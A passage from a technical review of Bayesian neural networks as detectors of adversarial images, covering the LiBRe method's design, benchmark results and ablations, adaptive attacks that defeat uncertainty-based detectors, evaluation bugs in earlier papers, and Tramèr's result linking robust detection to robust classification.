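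Training maximises L* + αR, where α sets the strength of the reward. With γ = 0.5, a squared distance of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.3, while squared distances of 0.5 and 5 both give 0.5, so moving the copies further apart than that adds nothing to the reward. Deng's group chose 0.5 because clean images usually had a feature variance below that. For two copies, however, feature variance is half the squared distance, so the reward stops growing at a variance of 0.25.

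The reward cannot make the copies differ by itself. All copies start out identical, so the distance between their outputs is zero, and so is the gradient of the squared distance. The random assignment of images must first create small differences, which the reward can then enlarge.

For ImageNet, the fine-tuning took six epochs, which makes the method much easier to use than training a BNN from scratch. Deng and colleagues varied the noise limit ε_train at random between 8/255 and 32/255, half and twice the attacker's limit of 16/255 in the tests. They also blurred a small share of the noise to add smoother patterns. However, the method's settings do not carry over between tasks. The team used α = 1 for ImageNet, 100 for faces and 0.02 for object detection, a 5,000-fold range.

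### The savings in computation

The shared layers run only once per image. LiBRe then feeds their output to all 20 blocks in parallel using group convolution, which applies a separate set of filters to each copy of the data. On an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, with batches of 32 ImageNet images, Deng and colleagues found LiBRe only slightly slower than a single ordinary network and orders of magnitude faster than MC dropout or a full mean-field network with 20 samples.

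Making only the last residual block of a ResNet-50 Bayesian saves memory and computation because that block has about 4.5 million of the network's 25.6 million weights and accounts for about 0.22 billion of its 4.1 billion multiplications per image.

| Version | Numbers stored | Storage | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 4.1 billion |
| LiBRe, 20 last blocks | 110 million | 441 MB | 8.3 billion |
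| Mean-field, 20 samples | 51.2 million | 205 MB | 82 billion |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 512 million | 2.05 GB | 82 billion |

LiBRe does about twice the arithmetic of the ordinary network, which is a tenth of what 20 complete passes would take. The rest of the measured speed-up must come from running the copies in parallel and not drawing new random weights. LiBRe needs more than twice as much storage as a mean-field network. For most users, the extra speed is worth the extra storage, and it largely answers the complaint about slow inference.

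### Results on photographs

Deng and colleagues compared LiBRe with MC dropout and two mean-field networks, one with random weights in every layer and one with them only in the last few. All four used feature variance as the score. In the transfer tests, the attacker computed the adversarial images on a ResNet-152. These tests included PGD, the momentum iterative method, a translation-invariant attack, which smooths the gradient, and a diverse-inputs attack, which computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image.

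| Method | Top-1 accuracy | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, momentum | AUROC, translation-invariant | AUROC, diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.13% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| MC dropout | 74.86% | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.605 |
| Mean-field, last layers | 76.06% | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.510 | 0.018 |
| Mean-field, all layers | 75.24% | 0.241 | 0.205 | 0.504 | 0.150 |
| LiBRe | 76.19% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

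LiBRe correctly classifies about 30 more of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This gain is negligible, but it is important that accuracy did not fall. The mean-field network with random weights only in its last layers also kept almost all of its accuracy, but it detected attacks no better than the one with random weights in every layer. Restricting the randomness therefore preserves accuracy and saves computation, but LiBRe's improvement in detection must come from something else.

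Deng's group also ran ten attacks directly on each network. The comparison includes two non-Bayesian detectors: Feinman's density score and local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances from an image to its neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. The group trained these two detectors on examples of each attack before testing them on that attack, an advantage LiBRe did not have.

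| Detector | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Diverse inputs | Lowest AUROC over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density score | 0.639 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.846 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| MC dropout | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 | 0.577 |
| Mean-field, last layers | 0.029 | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Mean-field, all layers | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 | 0.102 |
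| LiBRe | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

The two non-Bayesian detectors were slightly better than LiBRe against PGD and Carlini-Wagner. LiBRe's advantage is that it had no weak spot among the ten attacks for an attacker to exploit. It also reached 0.969 against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them.

All of these tests used a fairly large budget of 16/255. Deng and colleagues did not test smaller changes, which give a detector less to find. Later results on other data are much weaker. Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, tested LiBRe on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and got AUROCs from about 0.53 to 0.92. They were proposing a rival detector and may not have tuned LiBRe carefully, but results near 0.5 suggest at least that the method needs adjusting for each new dataset.

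### Faces and objects

The second test was face recognition with an IResNet-50, a network that turns each photograph into a list of features and classifies two photographs as the same person or different people by comparing their lists. Deng and colleagues trained it with three loss functions and measured its accuracy on seven sets of face pairs. LiBRe raised ten of the 21 results, lowered ten and left one unchanged, and no result changed by more than 0.34 percentage points.

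Its detection was almost perfect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for nine attacks under all three loss functions. MC dropout scored between 0.794 and 0.889 against FGSM, and the mean-field network with random last layers scored between 0.001 and 0.155. Each attack took two photographs of one person and pushed their features apart so that the system would fail to match them, which is how someone would evade a watchlist. Unlocking another person's phone would require pushing two people's features together, which the group did not try.

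Object detection was harder. A detector has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it, and the attack targeted both the boxes and the names. Deng and colleagues made the three output branches of YOLOv5-s, a small object detector, Bayesian. They tested it on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, using mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. The mAP fell from 0.559 to 0.545 when a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half, and from 0.357 to 0.344 under a stricter average over several overlap limits.

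The AUROC was 0.957 for FGSM, 0.936 for BIM, 0.972 for PGD and 0.966 for the momentum attack. These are good results on a task that few detectors of adversarial inputs had been tested on. However, LiBRe lowered accuracy somewhat on this task, and Deng's group had no other detector to compare it with.

### Which parts do the work

The baselines in the main tests had no reward for disagreeing about noise, so those comparisons mix the effect of LiBRe's posterior with the effect of the extra term. Deng and colleagues separated the two to some extent by changing one part at a time on ImageNet:

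| Variant | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiBRe, complete | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| LiBRe, one copy per batch | 0.433 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.247 |
| LiBRe, softmax variance as the score | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |
| MC dropout, softmax variance as the score | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.752 |
| Mean-field, last layers, noise term added | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
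| Mean-field, all layers, noise term added | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |

The noise term greatly improved detection by the mean-field networks. With random weights in only the last layers, the AUROC rose from 0.029 to 0.990 against FGSM and from 0.021 to 0.989 against the diverse-inputs attack. LiBRe's ensemble scored a few hundredths higher for most attacks, but the mean-field network with random weights in every layer was slightly ahead for PGD. Results for LiBRe without the noise term are missing. They would show how much the 20 copies detect when they differ only because of their Bayesian training.

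The noise term alone is not enough, however. When every image in a batch went to the same copy, FGSM detection fell below chance even with the noise term. The group attributes this to noisy gradients in the shared layers, which spoil the training.

MC dropout scored 1.000 against PGD with feature variance but only 0.049 with softmax variance. The sampled networks agreed on the wrong label more closely than they usually agree on the right one, while their hidden features varied more than usual. Deng and colleagues suggest that the network's final step discards information that is irrelevant to the label but relevant to uncertainty.

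A simpler possibility is that the feature variance partly reflects the size of the features. Doubling all the features in every copy quadruples the variance, although the copies may only become more confident of the same answer. A PGD attack that drives the network towards a confident mistake probably enlarges the features, and a one-step FGSM attack may shrink them. That would explain why mean-field networks without the noise term detected PGD almost perfectly and ranked FGSM almost in reverse. Dividing the variance by the size of the features would easily test this.

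Feature size cannot explain every such reversal, because scores computed from probabilities also show one. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), epistemic scores did worse than total and aleatoric ones against FGSM with a budget of 8/255, but best against PGD. The PGD images in that experiment had caused a single model to make wrong predictions with high confidence. The attacks on LiBRe and its baselines were computed from the average prediction of 20 samples, so they had to make the samples agree. This difference probably explains why softmax variance did so badly against PGD in the LiBRe experiment while epistemic scores did well in the 2024 one.

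### Harmless noise

LiBRe trains the copies to disagree about photographs with added random noise, so the detector will probably also reject noisy photographs that nobody has attacked. Uniform noise with a limit of 16/255 has a standard deviation of about 9 intensity levels, which is visible as grain like that produced by cameras in poor light.

Feinman's group had guarded against this by including noisy images among the harmless ones. Deng and colleagues tested only clean images as harmless examples, so one cannot tell from the published AUROCs whether their method detects attacks or just noise. An owner could try to fix this by training on noisy photographs as harmless examples, but that would work directly against the noise term.

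Deng's group justify the noise by saying that uniformly perturbed images "encompass all kinds of adversarial examples". This is true only in the sense that the random draw could produce any change within the budget, and it practically never produces one close to an attack. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the network is roughly linear, FGSM pushes every value by ε in the harmful direction, and the pushes add up to 150,528ε. Random noise pushes some values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so its net push in the harmful direction is typically about 224ε, or 1/672 as much.

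The noise and the attacks share a fine-grained texture that clean photographs lack, so a network could learn to react to that texture without learning anything about attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that uses this idea and has no Bayesian component. The detector is an ordinary classifier trained to tell real photographs from versions with random noise added point by point or in small blocks. It was trained without any attacks and had no access to the system it protected. The main tests used faces, but the approach also reached AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.993 against attacks on ImageNet pictures.

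Those figures are close to LiBRe's, although the two detectors were not tested on the same attacks under the same conditions. Most of LiBRe's success may plausibly come from training on noise, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same noise might have done nearly as well. Deng and colleagues did not include such a classifier among their baselines.

### An attack that also seeks low uncertainty

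In Appendix D, Deng and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective so that it would keep the feature variance low as well as cause a wrong prediction. The table compares the results on ImageNet with those of the ordinary attacks.

| Attack | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, attack that also lowers uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, L2 version | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| Diverse inputs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
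| BIM | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| BIM, L2 version | 0.983 | 0.254 |
| PGD | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| PGD, L2 version | 0.993 | 0.221 |
| Translation-invariant | 0.994 | 0.199 |
| Momentum | 0.996 | 0.163 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.985 | 0.036 |

Seven of the ten attacks lowered the AUROC to far below 0.5. For the modified Carlini-Wagner attack, a threshold strict enough to catch most of the adversarial images would also reject nearly all the clean ones.

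The three attacks that LiBRe still detected are poorly suited to the second goal. Both versions of FGSM take a single step, so they cannot correct the uncertainty after changing the label. The diverse-inputs attack computes its gradients on transformed copies of the image, and a change that lowers the variance for a resized copy may not lower it for the original. An attacker can choose a different method, so detecting these three offers little protection.

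Deng and colleagues do not report how many of the low-uncertainty images still fooled the classifier, and an attack can keep uncertainty low without fooling it. Such failures are unlikely to explain all seven results, because the budget was large and an ordinary ResNet-50 has little resistance to any of these attacks.

Deng et al. accept that an attacker with full knowledge of LiBRe would probably defeat it, but they consider it powerful if its details stay secret. Their transfer tests support the second claim only for attackers who ignore the detector. The method and its code are public and ResNet-50 is a standard network, so an attacker could fine-tune a private copy of LiBRe, compute low-uncertainty images on it and send them to the target. Deng et al. did not test whether such images would transfer, and the question remains open. They suggest adversarial training as a possible defence,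 but this would bring back the extra training computation and the loss of clean accuracy that LiBRe was meant to avoid.

### Whether the detector is still Bayesian

The 20 copies and the weight decay follow approximately from the ELBO, but the noise term does not. Deng and colleagues say this term makes the learned posterior deviate slightly from the true Bayesian one, but "slightly" is hard to defend when the term raised one network's AUROC from 0.029 to 0.990.

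The noise term cannot be read as a prior belief that noisy images are unfamiliar. A prior and a likelihood each assign a value to a single setting of the weights, and the ELBO averages those values over q. The noise term assigns a value to a pair of settings, based on how far apart their outputs are. No choice of prior or likelihood would produce this term, because it describes a property that the whole distribution should have. The copies differ on noisy images because training rewarded them for differing, whether or not the data determine the answer.

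Under the Bayesian argument, the model should be uncertain about any input unlike the training data, however the attacker produced it. LiBRe's disagreement is a learned response to one kind of change, so it should work best on attacks that resemble uniform noise and less well on others, such as a printed sticker, a small rotation or a smooth shift in colour. The tests give only slight evidence of this, in that the lowest AUROC in the transfer tests, 0.982, came from the attack that smooths its gradients.

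Deng and colleagues compared the directions of the copies' 20 weight vectors and found that the copies were diverse by this measure. But with softmax variance as the detection score, LiBRe's AUROC against PGD was 0.361, so the copies tended to agree about the label of an attacked image even more than about that of a clean one. They differ mostly in features that do not change the answer, so a user learns little from their diversity about whether the prediction is in doubt.

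### A Gaussian on the final layer

LiBRe's idea of restricting the randomness came from earlier work that made only the final layer Bayesian. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses a known fault of ReLU networks. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%, however meaningless the input becomes.

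Their remedy leaves the trained network as it is and puts a Gaussian distribution over the final layer's weights, using the Laplace approximation. For two classes, let φ be the features entering the final layer, μ the mean of its weights and Σ their covariance. The raw output, which a logistic function turns into a probability, becomes approximately

z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) × φᵀΣφ)

For a single feature φ whose weight has mean 2 and variance 1, an ordinary network gives a probability of 88.1% when φ = 1 and practically 100% when φ = 10. The Bayesian version gives 84.5% and 95.9%, and its probability never exceeds 96.1%, however large φ becomes. This is because the formula's numerator and denominator grow at the same rate for large φ, so their ratio approaches a fixed value. A larger variance would lower that value. The formula also leaves the decision boundary where it was, so two-class accuracy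 does not change.

The method is fast. It took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 100 to 151 seconds for two Laplace approximations that covered every layer and drew 20 samples. Fitting the Gaussian took 23 seconds.

The guarantee applies to inputs far from the data, but adversarial images are deliberately close to it. In their one adversarial test, Kristiadi and colleagues started from images of pure noise and used PGD to make the ordinary network as confident as possible about them. They then measured how well the last-layer method's confidence separated these images from real ones. The AUROC was 0.053 on MNIST, 0.091 on CIFAR-10, 0.325 on SVHN and 0.002 on CIFAR-100. When they multiplied the noise by 2,000 before the attack, putting it far outside the range of real images, the AUROC was at least 0.996 on every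 dataset except MNIST.

The attack used nonsense images rather than altered photographs, but it did not even account for the Bayesian layer. Making all the layers Bayesian helped little. The better of the two all-layer methods reached 0.692 on MNIST but stayed below 0.1 on the other three datasets.

A Bayesian final layer can miss an attack because its uncertainty depends on the image only through φ. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until its features match those of a cat, the final layer receives the same numbers as for a real cat and must produce the same uncertainty. LiBRe has the same limit one block earlier, where the copies separate. Its fine-tuning also adjusts the shared layers, which can learn to pass on traces of noise, but an attacker with full access can try to remove those traces.

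### How much randomness a network needs

Despite this limit, the evidence on prediction is against making all the weights random. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, proved that a wide enough network with n outputs needs only n random numbers to represent any continuous distribution over those outputs. The random numbers enter an early layer as biases, and the fixed layers after it reshape them into the required distribution. Making only the final layer random is more restrictive for predicting quantities, because Gaussian weights there can produce only Gaussian outputs. This restriction does not apply to classification, because a fixed network can output any set of class probabilities.

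The theorem shows what such networks can represent, not what training will produce, so the experiments matter more. The table shows results for a Wide ResNet-28-10 with mean-field inference. The second measure, negative log-likelihood, penalises confident mistakes, and lower values are better.

| Random weights | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Log-likelihood loss, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Log-likelihood loss, CIFAR-100 |
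|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All layers | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| First layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Final layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Last block and final layer | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

The fully random network did worst on both measures, even though Sharma and colleagues had tuned settings only for it. Making only the last block and final layer random, the arrangement closest to LiBRe's, gave the best predicted probabilities. Sharma and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from full randomness with three other inference methods, including HMC on small networks.

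Sharma and colleagues questioned the argument that a fully random network is closer to the true posterior. They re-examined the HMC samples that Izmailov's group had released. The three chains all predicted the same class for about 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for less than 60% of images with some kinds of corruption. If each chain had explored the whole posterior, they should have agreed far more often. Even with that enormous computation, HMC apparently did not determine what the posterior predicts for altered images.

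For clean accuracy and well-calibrated probabilities, this is good support for LiBRe's decision to keep most layers fixed. Sharma and colleagues did not test attacks, however, and the best position for the random weights varied with the inference method, so their results do not show that the last block is the right place for a detector.

### Last layers or all layers in a 2025 comparison

*Adversarial Image Detection Based on Bayesian Neural Layers* (Ávila Moreno, Hortúa and Mora-Valencia, 2025) compared adversarial detection in networks with Bayesian layers only at the top and networks with Bayesian layers throughout. The detection method followed BATer in looking for unusual hidden outputs. The networks were VGG16 and VGG19, with either independent Gaussians or normalizing flows as the posterior. The data were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels.

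For each network, they measured how far the hidden outputs for attacked images lay from a reference distribution, and subtracted the same distance for unaltered images. A larger difference should make detection easier. The table gives these differences in Wasserstein distance for VGG16 on Fashion-MNIST, with the stronger of two PGD settings (a budget of 0.3) and one of two Carlini-Wagner settings:

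| Bayesian layers and posterior | Final outputs, PGD | Final outputs, Carlini-Wagner | Convolutional outputs, PGD | Convolutional outputs, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top only, flows | 2.68 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.25 |
| Top only, Gaussians | 1.66 | 0.17 | 5.12 | 0.66 |
| All, flows | 9.24 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| All, Gaussians | 6.35 | 0.76 | 4.67 | 0.91 |

Ávila Moreno and colleagues conclude that fully Bayesian networks separate the images best, and that a few Bayesian layers are a promising compromise when computing power is limited. The final outputs under PGD support the first claim, but under Carlini-Wagner the network with flows only at the top did better than both fully Bayesian networks. The largest distance for the convolutional outputs under PGD came from a network whose convolutional layers were deterministic, so a large distance there cannot indicate Bayesian uncertainty.

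The distance measure is a more serious problem. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten would multiply the distances by ten without making any attack easier to detect. Distances from different networks are therefore hard to compare, and Ávila Moreno and colleagues report no AUROC or false alarm rate that would allow a fair comparison. Changing the prior to a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution doubled one distance for a top-only network on MNIST, from 1.35 to 2.82, and slightly reduced it for the fully Bayesian one, from 1.93 to 1.87. They read this as evidence that heavier-tailed priors improve detection, but because the distances are not adjusted for scale, it could equally mean that the outputs had grown. Their attacks did not target the detector, and they recommend tests on larger images and more complex networks before anyone relies on either arrangement.

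## Attacks designed with the detector in mind

LiBRe detected nearly every attack until Deng and colleagues changed what the attack was aiming for, and other detectors based on uncertainty have failed in much the same way. An attacker who knows about a detector looks for an altered input x′ that meets three conditions together:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, ŷ(x′) ≠ y and U(x′) ≤ τ

An attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if the change to the input stays within the budget, the predicted label is wrong, and the uncertainty score U does not exceed the threshold τ above which the system rejects inputs. Without a detector, the attacker can ignore the condition on U. The detector therefore rules out some inputs that the attacker could otherwise have used. Its value depends on whether any usable inputs remain within the budget and how much larger the change must be to reach them.

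### The dropout detector in 2017

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined, but the dropout detector from Feinman's group was the hardest to defeat. They tested the dropout variance by itself, with 30 passes per image and a fixed threshold. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the adversarial images made with FGSM and JSMA, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. Against their own stronger attack, which did not take the detector into account, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

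Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack treated the classifier and the detector as a single function to be fooled, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their own objective. The variance comes from class probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so the optimiser could not balance the variance against the other goals.

They then left the variance out of the objective and looked for images that all the sampled dropout networks would give the same wrong label. The variance is low when the networks agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

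The attack did need larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 distance from the original rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68 with dropout detection. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1. Spread evenly over the image, the MNIST change is about 33 of 255 intensity levels per pixel, which a person may notice. The CIFAR-10 change is about 5 levels per colour value, too small for a person to see. Evading the density score from Feinman's group took slightly more distortion than evading dropout on MNIST (3.81), but the score was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images got a higher density than the originals.

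A fivefold increase is a real gain if something else limits the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in their study that was not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They attributed the gain to the fact that an attack that has to work for every random setting of the dropout units is nearly as hard as one that has to work on a network the attacker has never seen. Dropout therefore removes much of the advantage of full access, but the attacker can still succeed.

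### Confident mistakes on a smoother model

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) reported that simple thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. In a much less hopeful follow-up a year later, they searched for the smallest change to an input that made the classifier more than 95% confident of the wrong label without raising its uncertainty above that for the original input. They chose a Gaussian process because a BNN's uncertainty changes too abruptly between inputs for this kind of search.

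The tasks were small and had two classes, such as telling a 3 from an 8, a sandal from a sneaker, or spam from ordinary email. The attack succeeded every time, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty low increased the size of the change only slightly. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change per feature was 0.029 when the attack targeted only confidence and 0.030 when it also limited uncertainty. For spam, it rose from 0.006 to 0.008.

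More importantly, a BNN that had played no part in the attack misclassified many of the same inputs, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Carlini-Wagner examples that Grosse and colleagues computed on an ordinary network fooled the BNN less often, and its uncertainty was generally high when they did. An attacker may therefore do better by computing examples on another Bayesian model than on an ordinary network, even if the two Bayesian models have quite different designs.

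Grosse and colleagues concluded that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. Their evidence, from two-class problems and a Gaussian process fitted to 750 examples, is too limited to support so general a claim. But it did show that an attacker can cause wrong answers with low uncertainty for almost no extra effort, and later work on larger networks suggests the same.

### Errors behind the encouraging results

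Several later papers nevertheless reported that BNNs resisted or detected attacks. Feng and colleagues checked the four that had public code and that nobody had already refuted. They found mistakes in the code for every one, including an easy-to-make bug that all four shared.

Standard attack software takes a network's raw outputs and applies the softmax function to turn them into probabilities. A BNN has to average probabilities over its weight samples, so it has already applied softmax, and unmodified attack software applies it a second time. With ten classes, this badly flattens a prediction of 100% for one class to e/(e + 9), or 23%, with 8.5% for each of the other nine. The attack's gradient also fades as the BNN's probability for a wrong label approaches 100%, when it should remain strong.

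Feng's group found two further problems in Smith and Gal's detection experiment on cats and dogs. The network's batch normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they used the statistics of the current batch. The clean, noisy and adversarial images also went through in separate batches, so those statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to.

The other problem concerned the noisy images, which counted as harmless. Their pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This destroyed nearly all of their content and made them almost identical, so the network's epistemic uncertainty about them was very low. These artificially low scores made the detector look better than it was. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance. Feng's group then ran a stronger attack that also lowered uncertainty. It reduced the network's accuracy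 to 2% and fooled the detector.

The experiments that accompanied the vanishing-gradient theorem had a different weakness. They averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, when they should have followed the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. An attack on the average loss can use its whole budget on one network that was already wrong. For example, if three sampled networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.000001, their average loss is 4.6, which looks like a successful attack. But the averaged probability is 0.66, so the BNN still classifies the image correctly.

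The raw outputs in these experiments were also so large that they caused numerical overflow, and for many images the computed gradient was exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does little harm, but a zero gradient gives them no direction at all. Feng and colleagues rescaled the outputs while computing the attack and tested the resulting images on the original network. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked MNIST images that the network still classifies correctly:

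| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Mean-field | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Mean-field | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

These figures are about classification, so they do not measure how well the networks' uncertainty would have detected the attacks. Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains the published results, which came from faulty attacks, but they do not dispute the theorem itself.

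The fourth paper, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, added a training penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. It tested them with an attack that used a single random weight sample and a step size thousands of times larger than the perturbation budget. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.16, the corrected attack lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

### Four inference methods under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, MC dropout, mean-field inference (Bayes by Backprop) and function-space variational inference. The last method chooses the approximate posterior by how its functions behave as well as by its weights, and had given some of the best uncertainty estimates for images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacks drew ten weight samples at each step.

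None of the methods made classification noticeably more robust. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy to between 4.2% and 5.3% for the three Bayesian methods and to 4.7% for an ordinary network. The detection results, measured by average selective accuracy, were as follows:

| Data and network | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
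| | MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| | Mean-field | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| | Function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| | MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| | Mean-field | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| | Function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| | Mean-field | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
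| | Function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored about 20% under PGD+, far below the 50% expected from random rejection and close to the worst possible score. A system using them would mostly reject clean images and keep adversarial ones. The high scores under FGSM are partly due to failed attacks. With HMC on MNIST, for example, the network still classified 21% of the FGSM images correctly.

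The most damaging result is that PGD was almost as effective against the detector as PGD+ on CIFAR-10, even though PGD aims only for a wrong label and ignores uncertainty. For MC dropout on MNIST, PGD was slightly more effective than PGD+. PGD lowers the uncertainty as a side effect of making the network confident, as did the longer version of BIM in the tests by Feinman's group. An attacker can therefore defeat this kind of detector without knowing that it exists.

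HMC was the only method to beat chance on MNIST under PGD+, scoring 60% while the others scored between 17% and 27%. On Fashion-MNIST it fell below chance but still scored well above the rest. This is some evidence that better inference helps detection, and Feng and colleagues interpret it that way.

It is hard to know how far to trust this comparison, because the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights and trained on 10,000 images. Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept another 100. Each sample followed a path of 20 steps of size 0.001, for a length of 0.02, compared with 0.702 in the HMC experiment by Izmailov's group. A chain this short may not have explored much of the posterior. Longer chains could do better or worse, and nobody has run the same test on a large network.

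The tests were also limited to attackers with full access to the network and to budgets that are usual for such tests but large enough to make ordinary networks fail completely. With smaller budgets, robust accuracy varied widely with the random seed and training settings, and Feng and colleagues saw no marked advantage for BNNs. They did not repeat the detection tests at smaller budgets, but suggest doing so in future work.

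### Attacks on the uncertainty alone

An attacker may also want to change the uncertainty regardless of the label, for example to make unfamiliar images look familiar. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, and altered the house numbers to lower the network's uncertainty about them. The attack reduced the average selective accuracy of each of the three Bayesian methods from 78–81% to about 15.3%, practically the worst possible result. Recognising unfamiliar images is one of the main reasons for using a BNN, so this failure matters even to users who are not concerned about adversarial labels.

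An attacker can also raise the uncertainty about legitimate inputs so that the system rejects them. Arce and colleagues tested both raising and lowering uncertainty on a BNN with two hidden layers of ten units each, using MNIST digits as the familiar images and pictures of the letters A to J as the unfamiliar ones. With an L2 budget of 0.5, raising the entropy of the digits made the detector nearly useless. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but the same budget nearly erased the difference between the two groups.

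Adding a detector exposes a classifier to a new and underrated threat, which is attacks that raise the detector's uncertainty on ordinary images. If a system sends every rejected image to a person for checking, an attacker who can make ordinary images look suspicious can overwhelm the reviewers. The owner may then raise the threshold to reduce the workload, which lets more real attacks through.

The network in this test was tiny, and Arce and colleagues did not combine low uncertainty with a wrong digit label, so the experiment adds little to the evidence on adversarial detection. The work's main contribution is a general attack method that needs only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so it applies to regression as well as classification and to any way of approximating the posterior.

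### What a claim of robust detection implies

Finding the flaw in a detector can take months. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to identify suspicious claims in advance. It proves that any detector that works for all changes up to ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust to all changes up to ε/2.

Suppose that the detector is robust on an image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The new classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

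1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search is certain to find an input the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and accepted. Any other input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly, and the classifier returns the right answer. The argument resembles a standard fact about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

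To apply this to published detectors, Tramèr converts their error rates into a lower bound on robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on clean images)

One paper reported 75% robust accuracy for its detector on CIFAR-10, against L2 changes of up to 2.9. If that were true, a classifier with the same robust accuracy would exist for changes of up to 1.45, where the best existing classifier managed 30%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art, and none of the papers mentioned this. The detector from Feinman's group was among the 12. Its results implied a classifier with at least 43% robust accuracy, compared with 36% for the best existing one.

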